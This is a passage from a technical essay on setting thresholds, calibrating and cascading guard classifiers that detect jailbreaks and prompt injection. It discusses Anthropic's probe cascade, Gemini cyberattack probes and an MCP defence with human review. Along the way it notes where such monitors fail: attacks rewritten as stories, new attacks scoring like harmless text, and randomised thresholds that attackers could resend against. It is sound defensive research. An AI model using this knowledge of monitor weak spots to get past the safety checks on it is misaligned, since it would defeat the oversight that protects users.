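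A standard correction for one-sided samples is to weight each example in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Here, precision was 68% and the AUROC 0.85 with these weights, both lower than without them, though the team used a different variant of the classifier for this test. They explain that the transactions most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be investigated, so the weights reduce the influence of the examples that matter most for alerts. The same method worked when they selected examples at random from transactions above €500.

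The experiment concerns training, but recalibration on flagged messages has a related bias. If an operator has a single score and reviews every message above one threshold, the reviewed messages have the right share of attacks at each score above it. Below the threshold there are no labels, so the calibration map is a guess. With several categories, the map can be wrong even where labels exist. Suppose 1,000 messages score 0.05 for violence, and the system flagged 20 of them for fraud. Reviewers find that 6 of the 20 are extortion threats, which count as violent. Of the 980 unreviewed messages, 4 are violent. Calibrating on the reviewed messages would map a violence score of 0.05 to a probability of 30%, when the true share is 1%.

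Waiting for complaints works less well for guard classifiers than for payments, because a cardholder has good reason to report a missed fraud, while a user whose jailbreak worked has no reason to report it. An operator who counts every unflagged message as harmless after a month will measure 100% recall, however many attacks the classifier misses.

### Checks on production traffic

Some failures show up in the scores alone. Under prior shift with rare attacks, the share of production messages in any range of scores stays close to the share of harmless test messages in that range. Suppose the share of messages that the example classifier flags rises from 1.1% to 2.1%. If only the prevalence had changed, it would have to have risen from 0.1% to 1.2%. Reviewing 50 flagged messages can show whether it did. About 26 of them will be attacks if attacks have become twelve times as common, but only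 about two will be if harmless traffic has changed instead.

Comparing score distributions from week to week is therefore a sensitive test for new kinds of harmless traffic, but it is likely to miss new attacks, which are too few to change the distribution visibly.

False-positive rates should be tracked separately for each source of traffic, such as a customer, language or tool. Among Shire and Kim's public hard benign messages, DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 37.0% of the prompts from the LMSYS collection, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The training data included paraphrases of other OpenAssistant and Dolly prompts but nothing from LMSYS, which may explain part of the difference. The overall rate can also change while the rate for each source stays the same. If a classifier flags 0.5% of harmless messages from a shopping assistant and 5% of those from a coding tool,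 and the coding tool's share of traffic grows from 10% to 30%, the overall rate nearly doubles, from 0.95% to 1.85%.

To find missed attacks, someone has to read messages that the system did not flag. In the example, a random audit of 5,000 unflagged messages finds 0.5 attacks on average while recall is 90%, and 2.8 after recall drops to 45%. An operator who investigates whenever an audit finds three or more attacks would have a false alarm in about 1.5% of audits before the drop and would detect the drop in about half of the audits after it, so two or three audits would probably be enough.

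Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes an audit more efficient at finding attacks like those that MTK narrowly missed on Llama 2. Some of the sample still has to come from the lowest scores, because a new kind of attack may score no higher than harmless text, and an audit that skips those scores would miss it.

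## Setting thresholds and adding a second stage

Once a score is a correct probability for production traffic, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a message is harmful with probability p. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FP for the false alarm. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN for the miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)C_FP is no more than pC_FN, which means

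p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the operator blocks some messages that are 99% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

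### From a cost ratio to a raw score

The 1% threshold, or odds of 1 to 100, applies to the corrected probability. For a classifier trained on balanced data and used at a prevalence of 0.1%, the logit correction divides the odds by 999, so the raw odds have to reach 9.99, which is a raw score of 0.91. An operator who left the raw threshold at 0.5 would be treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

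When the prevalence is uncertain, so is the right threshold. If a labelled sample puts the prevalence between 0.05% and 0.18%, as in the earlier example, the right raw threshold could be anywhere from 0.95 down to 0.85. Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier needs good calibration only around the threshold in use, or across the range of possible thresholds if the prevalence is uncertain. The operator should therefore check calibration between 0.85 and 0.95, and can ignore errors at 0.30 unless they push a score across the threshold.

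Correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. Elkan's general formula replaces C_FP with the difference in cost between blocking and allowing a harmless message, and C_FN with the difference between allowing and blocking a harmful one. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the situation before the decision. An operator of a guard classifier can easily get this wrong by counting 100 units of harm for each missed attack and also a benefit of 100 for each blocked one. This counts the same harm twice and lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.5%.

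The costs can also differ from message to message. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance, approving a fraud costs the full amount x, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x. The bank should then refuse if the probability of fraud is at least

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x),

which is 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, also tunes a fraud detector with costs that depend on the amount. An agent's tool calls are a natural place for the same idea, since a hijacked calendar lookup does less damage than a hijacked bank transfer.

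### Categories with different costs

If each category has its own cost of a miss, it also gets its own threshold. The costs and prevalences below are invented, and the classifier was trained on balanced data for each category:

| Category | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Prevalence | Threshold for the corrected score | Threshold for the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2 | 1% | 33% | 0.98 |
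| Fraud | 50 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.95 |
| Prompt injection | 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| Help with weapons | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.91 |

Prompt injection and help with weapons have the same raw threshold because weapons requests are 100 times as rare and missing one causes 100 times the loss. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that losses and prevalence affect the best decision rule only through one ratio, which is prevalence times the loss from a miss, divided by the share of harmless messages times the loss from a false alarm.

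Separate thresholds ignore risks that add up. Suppose a message has a corrected probability of 1.5% for fraud and 0.7% for prompt injection. Both are below their thresholds, but the expected harm of allowing the message is 0.015 × 50 + 0.007 × 100 = 1.45 false alarms, and blocking it costs at most 1. If the harms of several violations add up, the operator should block when

p_1C_1 + … + p_nC_n ≥ (1 − u)C_FP,

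where C_i is the cost of a miss in category i and u is the any-category probability. When attacks are rare, 1 − u is close to 1 for nearly every message, so a rough estimate of u is enough and the operator can avoid most of the trouble with dependent categories.

### A fixed false-positive budget

Few operators can quantify how much harm a missed jailbreak does. Many instead choose a maximum false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless messages they are willing to flag, and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It requires only a sample of harmless messages, with no need for attack examples, a prevalence estimate or calibrated scores.

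What the budget leaves out is how much recall it buys. Under the cost rule, lowering the threshold a little further is worthwhile as long as

extra recall / extra false-positive rate ≥ (1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN),

where π is the prevalence. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a cost ratio of 100, the right-hand side is 10. Raising the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points then has to bring at least one more percentage point of recall. An operator with some labelled attacks can use this to check whether a budget is far too tight or too loose for any plausible costs.

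If an attack campaign raises the prevalence to 1%, the right-hand side falls to 1 and the cost rule gives a much lower threshold, while a fixed budget does not change. A fixed budget can be an advantage because someone could flood the system with crude attacks and make it block more legitimate users if the threshold followed estimated prevalence.

### Thresholds that maximise F1

Many papers pick the threshold with the best F1 on the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and we can write it as

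F1 = 2 × flagged attacks / (flagged messages + all attacks).

F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the number of messages flagged plus the total number of attacks. Flagging one more message, with probability p of being an attack, adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2p to the numerator, which raises F1 if 2p is larger than the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, for calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5.

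The rule makes the threshold depend on the test set, so the operator doesn't choose how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Take the earlier classifier that gives a raw score of 0.99 to 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages. On balanced data, its best F1 is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.495, which treats a miss and a false alarm as about equally bad. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its best F1 is 0.165 and the threshold is 0.083, which treats a miss as 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

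Lipton and colleagues also show that whether a message is flagged can depend on the rest of its batch. A message with a probability of 0.1 is worth flagging if that is the highest probability in the batch. If it is instead batched with many messages that all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, and the message falls below the threshold of 1/3.

If a classifier can't tell messages apart and gives every one a score equal to the prevalence, flagging everything maximises F1. With 100 attacks in 100,000 messages, flagging every message gives an F1 of 0.1998%, and flagging a random half gives 0.1996%. An operator who tunes each category's threshold for F1 in a guard classifier with many categories may therefore end up flagging nearly all traffic for the categories that the classifier can't detect. Lipton and colleagues describe this problem for a system that assigns 26,853 subject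 labels to medical articles. If the system has lost the features that identify a rare label, the threshold that maximises F1 makes it predict that label often.

Choosing a classifier by F1 can also select one that catches fewer attacks at a given false-positive rate. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the classifiers were tested on an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests. The language model DeBERTa had a slightly higher macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless messages, than RoBERTa with added rules (75.3% against 75.0%). At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, DeBERTa caught 33.7% of the attacks and RoBERTa with rules caught 45.6%.

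### Choosing between the three

The cost rule is the right choice when the operator can estimate the cost ratio and the prevalence to within a factor of two or three and has checked calibration near the threshold. It is also the only one of the three rules that specifies how to treat categories that differ in harm.

A false-positive budget is defensible when the prevalence is unknown or unstable, or when something other than the harm from errors sets the limit, such as the number of flags reviewers can read in a day. It is a sensible default for a new deployment, which has many harmless messages but few attacks.

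Maximising F1 is a reasonable way to compare classifiers on one dataset whose attack prevalence resembles production, but it is hard to defend as a way to set a production threshold. It makes the weight given to a missed attack depend on the composition of the test set. Most test sets in this field are about half attacks, so the F1 threshold transfers poorly to production even if the scores are perfect.

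### How many messages a low error rate takes

An operator needs about 100 false positives to measure a false-positive rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. If the rate is 0.1%, this takes about 100,000 harmless messages. If the operator allows a total false-positive rate of 1% and splits it equally over PGuard's 29 categories, getting 100 false positives in each category takes about 290,000 harmless messages, but the operator can use the same messages for every category.

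Zero errors in a test of 3,000 harmless messages shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Even a classifier with a true error rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 messages. To have a roughly 80% chance of showing that such a classifier's error rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 20,000 messages.

Choosing a threshold takes as much data as checking one. With 3,000 harmless messages and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the third-highest score, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.24%. With 100,000 messages, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score, and the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%. These figures assume that the messages are independent and come from traffic like the operator's.

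To count false positives among 100,000 messages, the operator only has to score them all and read the ones above the threshold. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that means reading about 150 messages, of which 50 are attacks.

Published tests are often far too small for the rates they report. The familiar test data in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* includes only 40 harmless prompts, so "recall at a 1% false-positive rate" means recall with no false positives. One detector there had a macro-F1 of 84.6% but a recall of zero at the 1% setting. A single harmless prompt with a very high score would be enough to cause that.

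### Adding a second stage

A cascade lets an operator use a slow, accurate classifier without paying for it on every message. A cheap first stage reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, and a costlier second stage examines only those messages. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the second stage, tested alone on ordinary traffic, has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 messages:

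| | Attacks | Harmless messages | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the first stage | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Flagged by both, independent errors | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Flagged by both, if the second stage flags a fifth of the harmless messages it receives | 90 | 400 | 18% |
| Flagged by both, identical kinds of error | 95 | 999 | 9% |

With independent errors, precision reaches 82%, compared with 9% for the second stage alone. But the harmless messages that reach the second stage are no longer ordinary. They are the 2% that already looked like attacks to another classifier, such as questions about password security, and a second classifier trained on similar data will probably stumble over many of them too. In the last row, all 999 harmless messages that the second stage would flag in ordinary traffic are among those passed on. The cascade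 then saves computing but hardly improves precision. (Shared errors do have one small benefit: if both stages miss the same five attacks, the second stage loses no more.)

The second stage needs its own calibration for the same reason. If its classifier was trained on balanced data, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.4% when corrected to the 0.1% prevalence of all traffic, which is below a threshold of 1%. Corrected to the 4.5% prevalence of the messages that the second stage receives, the same score becomes 16%, and the operator should block. The 16% figure assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. If the second stage mostly repeats what the first stage found, the true probability is much lower.

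It is safer to fit the second stage's calibration map on labelled messages that the first stage has passed to it. This also requires far fewer labels, since 2,093 such messages contain about 95 attacks, and finding that many in unfiltered traffic would take about 95,000 labels. However, the messages passed to the second stage don't include the five attacks that the first stage missed, and no second stage can recover them. The operator should therefore choose the first stage's threshold for recall and use the second stage to reduce false positives.

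### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system against weapons-related jailbreaks divides the work this way. In an intermediate version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks collected from earlier testers. They set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone.

The first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much per call as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 messages, the first stage therefore cost as much as 33 second-stage calls, while the second stage ran only 10 times. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total cost, so the obvious next step was to make it cheaper.

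The production version replaces it with a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the protected model's internal activations as input. The model already computes these activations while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe scores the exchange token by token, and a single flag would stop the response, so one odd token could cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on logits averaged over 16 tokens, and they use a running average in operation.

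When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the second-stage classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

For example, a probe score of 0.90 and a classifier score of 0.20 have logits of 2.20 and −1.39, and the combined score is 0.64. Because the weights add up to 1, the combination is a weighted average of the logits, which is the cautious choice for two classifiers trained on similar data. The operator can set a threshold directly on the combined score, so it doesn't need to be a calibrated probability.

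| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged about one in 110 of those. Some of the savings came from a newer second-stage model and a better software pipeline rather than from the cascade. These had already cut the cost to a third in the intermediate version.

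The first three systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. That is close for a transfer from public data to production, and the error was in the more convenient direction, toward fewer refusals. Still, a refusal budget set on public data can be off by a factor of nearly three.

The security figures in the last two rows are based on very few vulnerabilities. Testers found five serious ones in 569,000 attempts against the older two-stage cascade and one in 198,000 attempts against the version with the probe. At the older system's rate, testers would find at most one in 198,000 attempts about half the time, so the data don't show that the probe made the system safer. They do suggest that the version with the probe, which uses much less compute, was not much weaker.

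Tests on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts give more direct evidence of why the probe helps. Pairing the probe with the second-stage classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, at the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Pairing two external language-model classifiers gave only a modest improvement. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the second-stage classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other. This fits the argument about correlated errors, since the probe reads the model's activations and the external classifiers read the text. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

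### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, instead of using a fixed budget. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2.

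This is the cost rule in another form. Expected cost weights the false-positive rate by (1 − π)C_FP and the miss rate by πC_FN, so weights of 50 and 5 imply

C_FN/C_FP = 5/50 × (1 − π)/π.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the weights imply that a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio used above. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the same weights imply a ratio of 1,000. Kramár and colleagues don't state a prevalence, so a reader can't tell which ratio they intended. Their published overall test errors also fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks better than the stated 5. A weight of 2 would lower the ratio at 0.1% prevalence to 40.

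They had first tried a weight of 1 for missed attacks and changed it because the probes missed too many. The table compares the two settings for the probe they selected, alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to do the same job:

| Error | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
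| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% |

Which weight is better depends on how common attacks are. We can compare the two using the rates for ordinary prompts and short attacks, counting each missed attack as 100 false alarms. With 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts, the heavier weight's errors are equivalent to about 1,560 false alarms and the lighter weight's to about 1,880. With only 10 attacks, the totals are 790 and 380, so the lighter weight is much better.

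The sample of long harmless prompts is also too small to give a precise rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged six of the 812 (0.7%), so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.6%.

The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to Gemini. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks anything without the second stage. Letting the probe both allow and flag prompts on its own saves more second-stage calls but risks false alarms that no other classifier checks.

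Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by starting from a policy that sends every validation prompt to Gemini. They then let the probe classify more and more prompts from the two ends of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per Gemini call avoided. The error falls at first, because the probe is more accurate than Gemini on the prompts to which it gives extreme scores. For a given computing budget, the best policy may be to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds, but they advise against this in a security system because an attacker could resend a prompt until it got the more lenient pair.

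With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower overall test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so it is fairer to call the two about equally good than to call the cascade better. The paper says the probe passes on 8% of prompts in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same, a fiftieth of the cost would mean about 2%.

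Gemini answers only yes or no in this cascade, so the operator can't adjust its threshold but can reword its instructions. Kramár and colleagues tried nine versions. Compared with the original, each reduced either false positives or misses but increased the other, much as moving a threshold would.

### When the second stage is a person

Many systems send uncertain messages to human reviewers, which makes it unclear what counts as a false positive. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system, which allows a request, refers it to a person or blocks it. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to tools. They first published the evaluation in April 2026, and the corrected version uses new runs from August.

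The system combines hand-written rules with a comparison to known attacks. On 5,000 test inputs, 1,521 of them harmless, the same run gives two very different sets of results:

| What counts as flagged | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Referred or blocked | 11.70% | 94.77% |
| Blocked only | 1.51% | 0.80% |

The system blocked 51 inputs and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of the total, to a person. Reporting the false-positive rate from the lower row alongside the recall from the upper row would wrongly suggest that one excellent detector achieved both.

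Even the 1.51% is a poor measure of the detector, because all 23 harmless inputs that the system blocked had triggered a filter meant for the model's *output*. The software ran this filter on the start of the input by mistake, and it reacted to words such as "password". The 11.70% is uncertain too, because about two thirds of the test inputs consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the label can be predicted from the wrapper alone. On distinct texts without wrappers, the false-positive rate was 21.1%.

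The share of traffic referred depends on prevalence, as precision does, and attacks made up 70% of the test inputs. If the same fractions of attacks and harmless requests were referred in 100,000 requests with 100 attacks, the referrals would include about 94 attacks and 10,200 harmless requests. The share of traffic referred would drop to about 10%, but a reviewer would read about 108 harmless requests for each attack.

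Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested a version in which a local language model examines part of the review queue, at about 2.5 seconds per request. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them correctly, which raised the precision of blocks from 55% to 95%. The usual metrics don't show this change, because the results are identical to the earlier ones when referrals and blocks are counted together, as in the upper row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, though, the extra stage looks much worse. Per 100,000 requests, it would spare reviewers about 3,200 harmless ones but raise the number wrongly blocked from 1,500 to 4,700, and fewer than 1% of blocks would be correct.

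The language model also classified 90 of the referred inputs as harmless, but the system's rules didn't let it release them. Releasing them would have removed 57 false positives and added 33 misses. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, this change would do much more harm than good on the test data. But it would be worth making in production traffic with 100 attacks per 100,000 requests, where it would remove about 3,700 false positives and add about one miss.
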